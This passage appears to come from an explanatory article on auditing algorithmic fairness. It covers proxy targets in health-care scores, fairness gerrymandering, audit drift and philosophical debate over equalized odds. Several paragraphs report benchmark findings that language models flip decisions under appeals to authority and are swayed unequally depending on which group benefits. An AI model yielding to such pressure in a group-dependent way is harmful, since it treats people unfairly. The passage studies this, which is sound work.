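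The study's best-known figure, 46.5 percent, comes from a simulation. Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those above the automatic cutoff. The researchers raised that share to 46.5 percent by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) attributes this rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. The experiments that actually changed the label had a smaller effect. Among the patients with the highest predicted risk, 14.1 percent were Black when a new model predicted cost and 26.7 percent when it predicted chronic conditions.

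The manufacturer used its own data on 3.7 million patients to confirm the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. The new version reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 percent.

To check for a wrong target, auditors can choose a second outcome closer to the system's purpose and compare it across groups among people with the same score. This need not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that the AEquity tool could compare the candidate labels in the health-cost case using 1,024 patients, about 3 percent of those available. Before calculating a score, it is also worth asking who chose the target, what alternatives they considered and why the target represents the real goal. Ragnedda and Ruiu want every audit to state the answers.

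### Unfairness to combinations of groups

A classifier can have equal error rates for men and women, and for Black and white people, but different error rates for Black women and white women. Suppose a company screens 200 Black women, 200 Black men, 200 white women and 200 white men, and half of each group is qualified.

| Applicants | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 90% | 10% |
| Black women | 60% | 30% |
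| White men | 60% | 30% |
| White women | 90% | 10% |
| All men, all women, all Black people, all white people | 75% | 20% |

The difference score is 100 percent by sex or race alone, but 70 percent across the four combinations of sex and race. The ratio score across those combinations is 33 percent.

In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) describe an extreme case in which a classifier accepts all Black men, all white women and nobody else. They call the problem "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party. It can happen by accident, because a training method that equalizes rates only by sex and by race does not require them to be equal within combinations of the two.

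An auditor can easily check the four groups defined by two yes-or-no attributes, but twenty such attributes define more than a million groups. An auditor also can't demand equal error rates for every possible set of people, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a fairly simple rule can describe, such as a combination of attributes or a weighted sum of them above some cutoff.

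Finding the worst-treated group is equivalent to a prediction problem. To audit the false positive rate (FPR), the auditor takes only the unqualified people and tries to predict from their protected attributes whom the classifier accepts. If a rule predicts this better than chance, the people it describes have an unusual FPR. Computer scientists have shown that such prediction problems are hard in the worst case, even for simple rules, so no fast method is likely to find the worst-treated group in every dataset. Ordinary methods such as regression often solve these problems in practice, so auditors can use them to search for mistreated groups, but a search that finds nothing does not prove that no such group exists.

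The team also built this search into training. In each round, an "auditor" program looks for the group with the most unequal FPR, and a "learner" program adjusts the classifier to reduce its errors and the inequalities found so far. They tested this by predicting which of 1,994 American communities had high rates of violent crime. They defined the groups using 18 attributes, most of them about race.

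The study measured unfairness as the difference between a group's false positive rate (FPR) and the overall FPR, multiplied by the share of the data made up of actual negatives in that group. The available classifiers ranged from a 12 percent error rate with an unfairness of 0.025 to a 21 percent error rate with none. By comparison, predicting low crime everywhere would be wrong about 30 percent of the time. An unfairness of 0.025 could be a 25-point difference in FPR for a group whose actual negatives make up a tenth of the data. The weighting keeps the search from fitting noise in small groups, but it also means that a small group's FPR can be far above the overall rate without affecting the measure much.

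*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), a follow-up by the same team, used four real datasets. Classifiers trained to be fair only on single attributes were substantially unfair to subgroups. Training against subgroup unfairness greatly reduced it, often with only a small loss of accuracy.

A search cannot find a group if the auditor never recorded the attribute that defines it. In *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in health-care AI from 2020 to 2024 and counted the kinds of groups those studies compared.

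| Basis for the groups | Share of studies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 90% | Sex (67%), race or ethnicity (64%), age (36%) |
| Socioeconomic | 19% | Insurance (8%), income (7%), education (7%) |
| Clinical | 14% | Type of cancer, other illnesses |
| System or institution | 5% | Brand of scanner, location of hospital |

(A study could use more than one kind of group.)

The review searched a single database for papers on "bias mitigation", so other fields may differ. Mahamadou and colleagues also interviewed 28 patients, clinicians and developers about three AI tools at Stanford Health Care, asking among other things whether any groups were more likely to be harmed. The answers pointed to 11 groups at risk, most defined by illness or economic circumstances rather than by a legally protected attribute. Interviews don't show that a classifier makes more errors for these groups,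 but an auditor can use them to decide which attributes to record and test.

### Changes after the test

A score describes one classifier on one population, and may no longer hold if either changes. Suppose the hiring classifier accepts 90 percent of qualified people with conventional careers and 50 percent of those with unconventional ones. If three quarters of the qualified people in each group have conventional careers, the TPR is 80 percent in both. A recruiting campaign then brings in many qualified people from group B who changed careers, and the share of that group's qualified people with conventional careers falls to one quarter. Group B's TPR drops to 60 percent, although the classifier is the same.

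A change in the base rate alone would not affect equalized odds, so the company should check whether the characteristics of qualified or unqualified applicants have changed, not just how many there are of each.

Moving the decision threshold can also change the score, as it did in the British face-search test. An organization that expects to adjust its threshold should calculate the score at every setting it might use.

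People who act on a classifier's output can also undo its equal error rates. Suppose the classifier has a TPR of 80 percent in both groups. Recruiters then review its acceptances and turn away 5 percent of the qualified people from group A and 25 percent of those from group B. The TPR of the whole process is now 76 percent in group A and 60 percent in group B. Only a test of the final decisions would reveal this gap.

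Human review can also leave most of an existing bias in place, as the doctors' review did in the health-care case. Doctors could consider any patient above the 55th percentile for the program, and 19.2 percent of the patients who enrolled were Black. Choosing patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9 percent.

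Companies that rent a language model also face the risk that the provider will change or withdraw it. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models whether to invest in startups, and how much, when the founders differed only in name and university. By September 2026, the providers had retired two of four models tested in September 2025, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used.

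The remaining model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, still had the same name and received the same prompts. It offered more money to founders from elite universities in both years, but the premium shrank by about a fifth. The cause is uncertain, partly because the 2025 records did not include the model version returned by the provider. The test had no correct answers, so it did not measure equalized odds. But it shows that an audit can become outdated even if the customer changes nothing, whereas New York City accepts a hiring audit for up to a year. Facchini recommends recording the model version with every response and repeating the audit whenever the model changes.

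### Harms outside the decision

Equalized odds counts only decisions, so it does not measure how people fare before and after them. Suppose a benefits agency wrongly flags 5 percent of honest claimants in each of two groups, but clears those in one group within a week and those in the other after three months. The false positive rates are equal, but the second group suffers more harm. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that audits should count the delays, paperwork and appeals that a system imposes on people. An agency could find such disparities by comparing each group's waiting times and appeal success rates.

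With language models, a high score can also hide differences in how the model explains a decision and whether it changes that decision when a user objects. Fairness tests for these models often describe a case twice, changing only the person's identity, and check whether the decision changes. Many models now do well on these tests. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tested 11 models and found that changing demographic details reversed 2.2 percent of decisions on average, which was within the study's allowance for noise. Appeals to authority reversed 5.8 percent.

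*FairStress*, a benchmark that the nonprofit research institute Ai2 released on October 20, 2026, tests whether such appeals work equally well for every group. In each of its 300 scenarios, a model must choose between two people, for example for an engineering job or the last dose of a scarce drug. In some scenarios one candidate is clearly stronger, and in others the two are close. The benchmark also varies how openly the prompt reveals each candidate's identity, from no information to a suggestive name to an explicit label.

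It then adds an argument for one of the candidates, such as a claim that a senior leader recommends that person. A matched version makes the same kind of argument for the other candidate. With all the variations, the 300 scenarios become more than 13 million test cases.

With no demographic information, the models behaved almost symmetrically. They chose the stronger candidate at nearly the same rate in equivalent versions, and when candidates were close, they chose each about equally often. Their behavior became less symmetric as identities became more explicit. The same argument could be more likely to change a model's decision when it favored one group than when it favored another. Ai2 found this across open and commercial models, including the Claude and GPT families. The models' explanations and internal activity also differed when demographic information was present.

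Equalized odds could miss a bias that appears only when a user mentions someone else's preference. In an invented case, a model picks the stronger candidate in all 100 scenarios, whichever group that person belongs to, so it makes no errors and scores 100 percent. When a user then claims that the boss prefers the weaker candidate, the model switches in 10 scenarios if the weaker candidate is from group A and in 30 if that person is from group B, so its advice now favors group B.

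The benchmark assumes that a model should resist an argument equally whichever group benefits. Ai2 acknowledges that someone who wants decisions to compensate for past discrimination might reject this standard. That objection is strongest when the argument is about historical disadvantage, and much weaker when it is about a boss's preference, which gives no reason to treat the groups differently.

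Other studies found differences in how models talk to people. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), GPT-4 and a LLaMA model never refused a request, whatever the user's identity, but GPT-4 hedged its answers significantly more with younger men. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) assigned models a demographic identity and had them discuss questions with another model. They generally became more stubborn when the two disagreed, by an amount that depended on the identity.

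An auditor can find such differences by running each case with the identities swapped, arguing for each candidate in turn, and comparing how often the model changes its answer. The auditor should also have people rate the explanations and tone without knowing which identity the prompt contained.

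## Are equal error rates what fairness requires?

Fairness probably doesn't require equal error rates, even if every label is correct and the data are unlimited. A decision rule can have unequal error rates even though it treats everyone with the same risk alike, and some rules equalize error rates by treating people with the same risk differently. But philosophers and statisticians disagree about whether unequal error rates are evidence of unfairness.

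Much of the disagreement is about which people count as alike. Equalized odds compares people with the same true label, such as all qualified applicants, while its critics compare people who seem equally likely to be qualified given the available evidence.

### Equal risk, unequal error rates

Suppose a court knows each defendant's exact risk of reoffending. It assesses 800 defendants from each of two groups, A and B, and flags everyone whose risk is above 50 percent. Half the people in each group have a 10 percent risk. The other half have a 60 percent risk in group A and a 90 percent risk in group B.

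| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, would reoffend | 240 | 360 |
| Flagged, would not reoffend | 160 | 40 |
| Not flagged, would reoffend | 40 | 40 |
| Not flagged, would not reoffend | 360 | 360 |
| TPR | 86% | 90% |
| FPR | 31% | 10% |

The difference score is 79 percent, even though the court ignores group membership and treats people with the same risk alike. Group A has the higher false positive rate because the people the court flags in that group are closer to the threshold, so more of them would not have reoffended.

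Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this the problem of infra-marginality. Decisions about marginal cases, meaning people close to the threshold, show what standard the court applies. Error rates also depend on people further from the threshold, so they usually differ between groups when the spread of risk does. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend instead that decision-makers estimate risk as accurately as possible, choose an acceptable level of risk, and apply it to everyone.

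To satisfy equalized odds with the fewest errors, the court would have to flag 96 randomly chosen people from group B whose risk is 10 percent and let go 30 whose risk is 90 percent. Total errors would rise from 280 to 380, and nobody in group A would benefit. The score would be 100 percent, but people with a 10 percent risk would have a 24 percent chance of being flagged if they were in group B and no chance if they were in group A. Equal error rates are therefore not sufficient for fairness either.

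Infra-marginality also misleads investigators who compare how often decisions about each group turn out to be right. In the example, 60 percent of the people flagged in group A would reoffend, compared with 90 percent in group B, which wrongly suggests that the court flags people from group A on less evidence. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) developed a test that estimates the thresholds and the spread of risk together. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the simpler comparison can mislead in practice.

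The hiring classifier's unequal error rates could have the same innocent explanation. Its counts fit a company that accepts everyone with at least a 30 percent chance of being qualified. The people it accepts would have an average chance of 89 percent in group A and 47 percent in group B, and the people it rejects would average 18 and 9 percent. But the counts also fit a stricter standard for group B. The company might be accepting 50 people from group A who have a 40 percent chance, while rejecting 100 people from group B with the same chance. (The other 400 people it accepts from group A would then have a 95 percent chance, and the other 600 it rejects from group B about 3 percent.)

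Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a common threshold isn't always right. For example, a bank might set different lending standards for different groups to improve the long-run distribution of wealth. Estimating risk accurately can also require using group membership. Men usually pose a higher risk of later violence than women with comparable records, so a gender-neutral score can overstate women's risk. Wisconsin has adopted gender-specific tools for this reason.

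### Long's argument that thresholds are what matter

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal FPRs are not unfair in themselves. Anyone who decides under uncertainty exposes people to the risk of a wrong decision, and a fair procedure gives each person's interests the right weight. The decision threshold expresses that weight. If correct decisions do no harm, Long's formula for the best threshold simplifies to

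threshold = harm of a false positive ÷ (harm of a false positive + harm of a false negative)

The threshold is 50 percent if wrongly detaining someone is as bad as wrongly releasing someone, and 75 percent if it is three times as bad.

Groups can have different thresholds if errors harm them differently, but not just because their base rates differ. Long thinks pretrial detention may well be worse for black defendants and their communities. Suppose a wrongful detention is three times as bad as a wrongful release in group A, and the two are equally bad in group B. The court should then flag nobody in group A, since nobody there has a risk above 75 percent. The TPRs would be 0 percent in group A and 90 percent in group B, so the difference score would fall from 79 to 10 percent.

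Calibration matters to Long because a miscalibrated score changes the threshold without anyone noticing. If a score of 8 means an 80 percent risk for white defendants and a 60 percent risk for black defendants, a court that detains everyone with an 8 applies a harsher standard to black defendants. Long does not think calibration is enough, since a calibrated score can still be needlessly inaccurate, and a court can still choose the wrong threshold.

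Long's main example is a teacher who grades two sections of 30 students, giving only As and Bs. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. In both sections, 80 percent of the teacher's Bs are correct.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong Bs | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers that get a B | 10% | 40% |

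Filbert, a student in section 2, deserved an A but got a B. He complains that students like him were four times as likely to get the wrong grade as those in section 1. Long rejects the complaint with a three-step argument:

1. A higher FPR gives members of a group no reason to wish they belonged to the other group.
2. If an inequality gives nobody such a reason, nobody can complain that it makes the procedure unfair to their group.
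3. If nobody can make that complaint, the inequality is not enough to make the procedure unfair.

Step 1 is the most open to doubt. Long says that Filbert's risk was 20 percent, the chance that any B is wrong, and would have been the same in section 1. But 20 percent is the risk for a student who has already received a B. Before grading, a randomly chosen A paper had a 40 percent chance of a wrong grade in section 2 and a 10 percent chance in section 1. A student who knows their paper deserves an A seems to have a reason to prefer section 1, unless the A papers in section 2 were harder to recognize.

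The example also leaves out a teacher whose error rates are the same in both sections. If a teacher misjudged 20 percent of A papers and 20 percent of B papers in each section, the Bs would be less reliable in section 1, where 4 of 12 would be wrong, than in section 2, where 2 of 18 would be. So "the same grading procedure" could mean equal error rates just as easily as equally reliable grades.

Long also objects to what equalizing FPRs would require. The teacher would have to raise grades in section 2 or lower them in section 1, which seems unfair to students whose papers look equally good. If a high COMPAS score brought a cash payment instead of detention, equalizing FPRs would require a higher threshold for black defendants, so fewer of them would get the money.

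According to Long, equal false positive rates seem fair because they remind people of lotteries. If 150 people are known to be suitable for a trip and 30 must stay home, each should have the same 20 percent chance of exclusion. A court can't run such a lottery among people who won't reoffend, because it doesn't know who they are.

Long overstates one statistical claim, that a calibrated predictor with a common threshold always produces a higher FPR in the group with the higher base rate. In the court example, group A has the higher FPR, although its base rate is 35 percent and group B's is 50 percent.

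### Hedden's coins and rooms

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) gives the best-known argument against most statistical criteria, using an example with no difference in base rates. Each of 40 people receives a biased coin at random and then goes to one of two rooms at random. Each coin is labeled with its exact chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50 percent.

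| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 90% | 60% |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |

(The rates assume that the coins land heads as often as their labels predict.)

The difference score is 70 percent. Hedden's argument runs as follows:

1. If a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a criterion, that criterion is not necessary for fairness.
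2. The coin algorithm is perfectly fair. It uses only the relevant fact about each person, that fact has nothing to do with the room, and no other algorithm could be expected to predict better.
3. The algorithm violates equal TPRs, equal FPRs and eight other proposed criteria, including equal PPVs and demographic parity.
4. None of these ten criteria is therefore necessary for fairness.

Hedden rejects every criterion except calibration within each group as a requirement of fairness. He finds calibration intuitively compelling, because without it the same score would be different evidence depending on a person's group, but he claims only that it is "perhaps" necessary.

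Step 1 is a point of logic and step 3 is arithmetic, so critics have to reject step 2 or deny that the result applies to people. *People are not coins*, a reply summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, takes the second approach, concluding that Hedden's argument does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today and that some of the rejected criteria might still be necessary for them.

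A coin's label gives that coin's own chance of heads, but a hiring classifier estimates an applicant's chance of being qualified from other people's records, and the estimate depends on what the company chose to record. An applicant is also already qualified or unqualified when the company decides, while the coin has not yet landed.

The example is also very unusual, because a random split has only about a 1 in 138 billion chance of putting exactly these 20 people in room A. This doesn't weaken Hedden's logic, since a counterexample only has to be possible. But if thousands of people were assigned to each room at random, both rooms would have nearly the same mix of coins and nearly equal error rates. A large gap in error rates between large groups therefore suggests that something connects group membership with risk or with how well the algorithm predicts it.

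Hedden accepts that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness. He also accepts that race and gender, unlike the rooms in his example, influence people's features and behavior and have been the basis of oppression.

### Replies in defense of error rates

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) argues that equal positive predictive values are a poor standard of fairness because they concern what to believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns how to treat them. Hellman instead compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives between groups. A difference in this ratio is good reason to suspect unfairness, though it does not itself make a system unfair. For example, a court might tolerate more wrongful detentions in one group to avoid wrongful releases.

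The court example shows why the ratio can be evidence but not proof. The court applies the same threshold to both groups, yet there are four false positives per false negative in group A and one per false negative in group B.

Calibration has critics too. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that we don't consider ordinary hiring unfairly biased just because it lacks calibration, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

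In *Fairness Interventions in Classification*, Souverain and Égré (2024) reply to Long with two grading examples of their own. They treat Long's standard as equal precision, another name for equal PPV.

| | Deserve a high grade | Of these, get one | Deserve a low grade | Of these, get a high one | PPV of high grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, group 1 | 4 | 1 | 24 | 4 | 20% |
| Example 1, group 2 | 4 | 1 | 36 | 6 | 14% |
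| Example 2, men | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Example 2, women | 25 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

In example 1, the error rates are equal and the PPVs are not, but the grading does not seem unfair to either group. In example 2, the PPVs are equal, but the teacher recognizes every excellent man but only one in five excellent women. Souverain and Égré conclude that equal PPV is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

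Example 2 clearly shows bias that a test of error rates would catch, but it does not refute Long, who never claims that calibration is sufficient. Someone could object that the low grades in example 2 are all wrong, so the teacher's grades are not equally reliable overall. Souverain and Égré answer that requiring both high and low grades to be equally reliable amounts to requiring equalized odds. That is true only when base rates are equal. Suppose 80 percent of positive predictions and 80 percent of negative ones are correct in both groups, but the classifier predicts positive for half of one group and a quarter of the other. The TPRs are then 80 and 57 percent.

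One argument for equalized odds uses a model that predicts which Americans earn more than $50,000 a year. After correction, the model predicted a high income for 16 percent of people aged 17 to 29 and 59 percent of those aged 29 to 37. The true positive rates were 89 and 88 percent and the false positive rates were 3 and 4 percent, so the difference score was 99 percent.

Suppose a bank uses these predictions to decide on loans. A young applicant might complain, "If I were older, I would have a better chance." The complaint is true if the applicant's income would rise with age. But if income stayed the same, being older would barely change the applicant's chance, and Souverain and Égré think this is the right comparison for judging the model.

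That is a good reason to prefer equalized odds to demographic parity when the label is a plain fact such as income. It is a weaker answer to Corbett-Davies and Goel, who would compare applicants with the same evidence about them rather than the same true income.

### Risk depends on what the decision-maker knows

Corbett-Davies and Goel define a person's true risk as the probability of the outcome given the attributes the decision-maker can see. A person's "true" risk can therefore change when the decision-maker sees more attributes.

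Suppose the court could ask one more question, perhaps about housing, that would split the 400 people in group A with a 60 percent risk into 250 with a 90 percent risk and 150 with a 10 percent risk. If it doesn't ask, its risk estimates are still exact given what it knows, and it treats people with the same estimated risk the same way. But it flags 150 people it could have cleared by asking.

| | Without the question | With the question |
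|---|---|---|
| People flagged in group A | 400 | 250 |
| TPR in group A | 86% | 80% |
| FPR in group A | 31% | 5% |
| Errors in group A | 200 | 80 |
| Difference score | 79% | 90% |

In this version of the example, the gap in error rates pointed to a real problem the court could fix. Hardt and colleagues defend equalized odds partly for this reason, saying it moves the "burden of uncertainty" from the protected group to the decision-maker.

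A decision-maker can also choose to ignore useful information. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that, to avoid lending to minority applicants, estimates risk only from an applicant's neighborhood and leaves out income and credit history. If both groups default equally often within each neighborhood, the scores are calibrated. The bank also treats everyone with the same score alike, but it turns away reliable borrowers who live in high-risk areas. If most of those borrowers belong to the minority, comparing TPRs would reveal the problem.

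The case against equalized odds is strongest when nobody could reasonably obtain better information, because the court can then remove the gap in error rates only by treating people with equal risks unequally. If the court could easily ask a question that would help, having treated equal risks equally is a poor defense of the gap.

### Choosing a criterion by who gains and who pays

Another view is that different decisions call for different criteria. *Fair equality of chances* proposes that people who are equal in whatever justifies an advantage should have the same chance of getting it, regardless of their group. Which of the familiar fairness criteria follows from this principle depends on what is taken to justify the advantage.

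| What justifies the advantage | What the advantage is | Resulting criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The true label | The decision | Equalized odds |
| The decision | The true label | Equal predictive value |

In hiring, being qualified arguably justifies getting the job, which leads to equalized odds. In insurance, people who pay the same premium should arguably have the same expected payout. The premium is the decision and the payout is the outcome, so this leads to something like equal predictive value.

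Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, also argues that the right measure depends on the setting and on the harms different people might suffer. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, argues instead that a single formal criterion determines whether a procedure is fair, and that the distribution of benefits is a separate question of justice.

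Kasy (2024) objects in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* that most definitions of algorithmic fairness reflect the interests of the decision-maker, because they treat bias as a departure from maximum profit. Applying one threshold to accurate risk estimates is open to this objection, since a lender interested only in profit could choose the same rule. Kasy would instead measure how automated decisions change people's welfare between and within groups.

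Error rates can also matter indirectly on this view. Long notes that each wrongful detention may do more harm in a community that already suffers many of them. That extra harm would justify a higher threshold for the community, without assuming that equal error rates are valuable in themselves.

### Two causal stories with the same statistics

Hardt and colleagues prove that their own criterion is limited, because two lenders can produce identical statistics even if one appears to profile people by group and the other does not.

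The profiling lender knows each applicant's financial activity and the language they speak at home. Financial activity differs between groups only because repayment does. Language reveals the applicant's group but is otherwise unrelated to repayment. A score based on financial activity alone satisfies equalized odds. But the groups repay at different rates, so the lender predicts better by adding points for language.

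The other lender uses only wealth. Repayment depends on wealth and not directly on group, but one group is richer on average. This lender's best score is wealth itself, and that score violates equalized odds.

To show that the statistics can match exactly, let the group G be 1 or −1, with half of the applicants in each, and let the label Y be 1 for people who repay and −1 for people who don't. In the profiling story,

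Pr(Y = 1 | G) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2G))

financial activity = Y + random noise

best score = financial activity + G

The noise follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first formula gives repayment rates of 88 percent in one group and 12 percent in the other.

In the wealth story, wealth in each group follows a mixture of two bell curves with averages of G + 1 and G − 1. The curve with the higher average makes up 88 percent of the mixture in the richer group and 12 percent in the poorer one. Repayment then depends only on wealth:

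Pr(Y = 1 | wealth) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2 × wealth))

The profiling lender's score equals Y + G + noise, so within each group it follows the same mixture of bell curves as wealth. By Bayes' rule, the chance of repayment at a given score is also the same as in the wealth formula. Score, label and group therefore have the same joint distribution in both stories.

| Rule, in either story | TPR in the two groups | FPR in the two groups | Difference score | Correct decisions |
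|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend if the best score is above 0 | 98%, 50% | 50%, 2% | 52% | 92% |
| Lend if the best score minus G is above 0 | 84%, 84% | 16%, 16% | 100% | 84% |

Subtracting G makes the error rates equal in both stories. In the profiling story, it removes the points a person gets for belonging to a group. In the wealth story, it instead takes points away from members of the richer group and gives them to members of the poorer one. Hardt and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination" and compare it to affirmative action.

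No test that uses only predictions, labels and groups can distinguish these lenders, including tests of calibration and demographic parity. Access to the lenders' data doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a dataset could contain language, financial activity and wealth and still fit both stories. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a violation of equalized odds as a reason to investigate. They don't regard passing or failing as proof of whether a system is fair.

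### What causal knowledge would add

An investigator can tell the two stories apart by finding out what affects repayment. If wealth does, giving extra money to a random sample of borrowers should raise their repayment rate. If the score only combines a symptom of reliability with a marker of group membership, changing those inputs would not make anyone more likely to repay. If such an experiment is impossible, the investigator has to rely on knowing how each feature arises and why it should matter.

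The hiring company could investigate its classifier in the same way. Suppose it finds that the classifier rejects qualified people from group B more often because they have more career gaps. It could hire some people with gaps at random and see whether they perform worse than otherwise similar employees. If they don't, the classifier may be using career gaps as a sign of group membership, and the company has good reason to remove gaps from the classifier's inputs.

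Knowing the causes does not settle every moral question. In the wealth story, one group may be poorer because of past discrimination, and a lender that relies on wealth would pass that disadvantage on. Hedden would say that the unfairness lies in society, not the algorithm, and would prefer to correct it directly. Similarly, Hedden suggests that a city worried about how a congestion charge affects poorer drivers could keep the charge and cut their taxes. But the people who build an algorithm usually can't change taxes or pay reparations. Hedden accepts that where such reforms are out of reach, the harm done by even a fair algorithm can be a good reason to change or abandon it.
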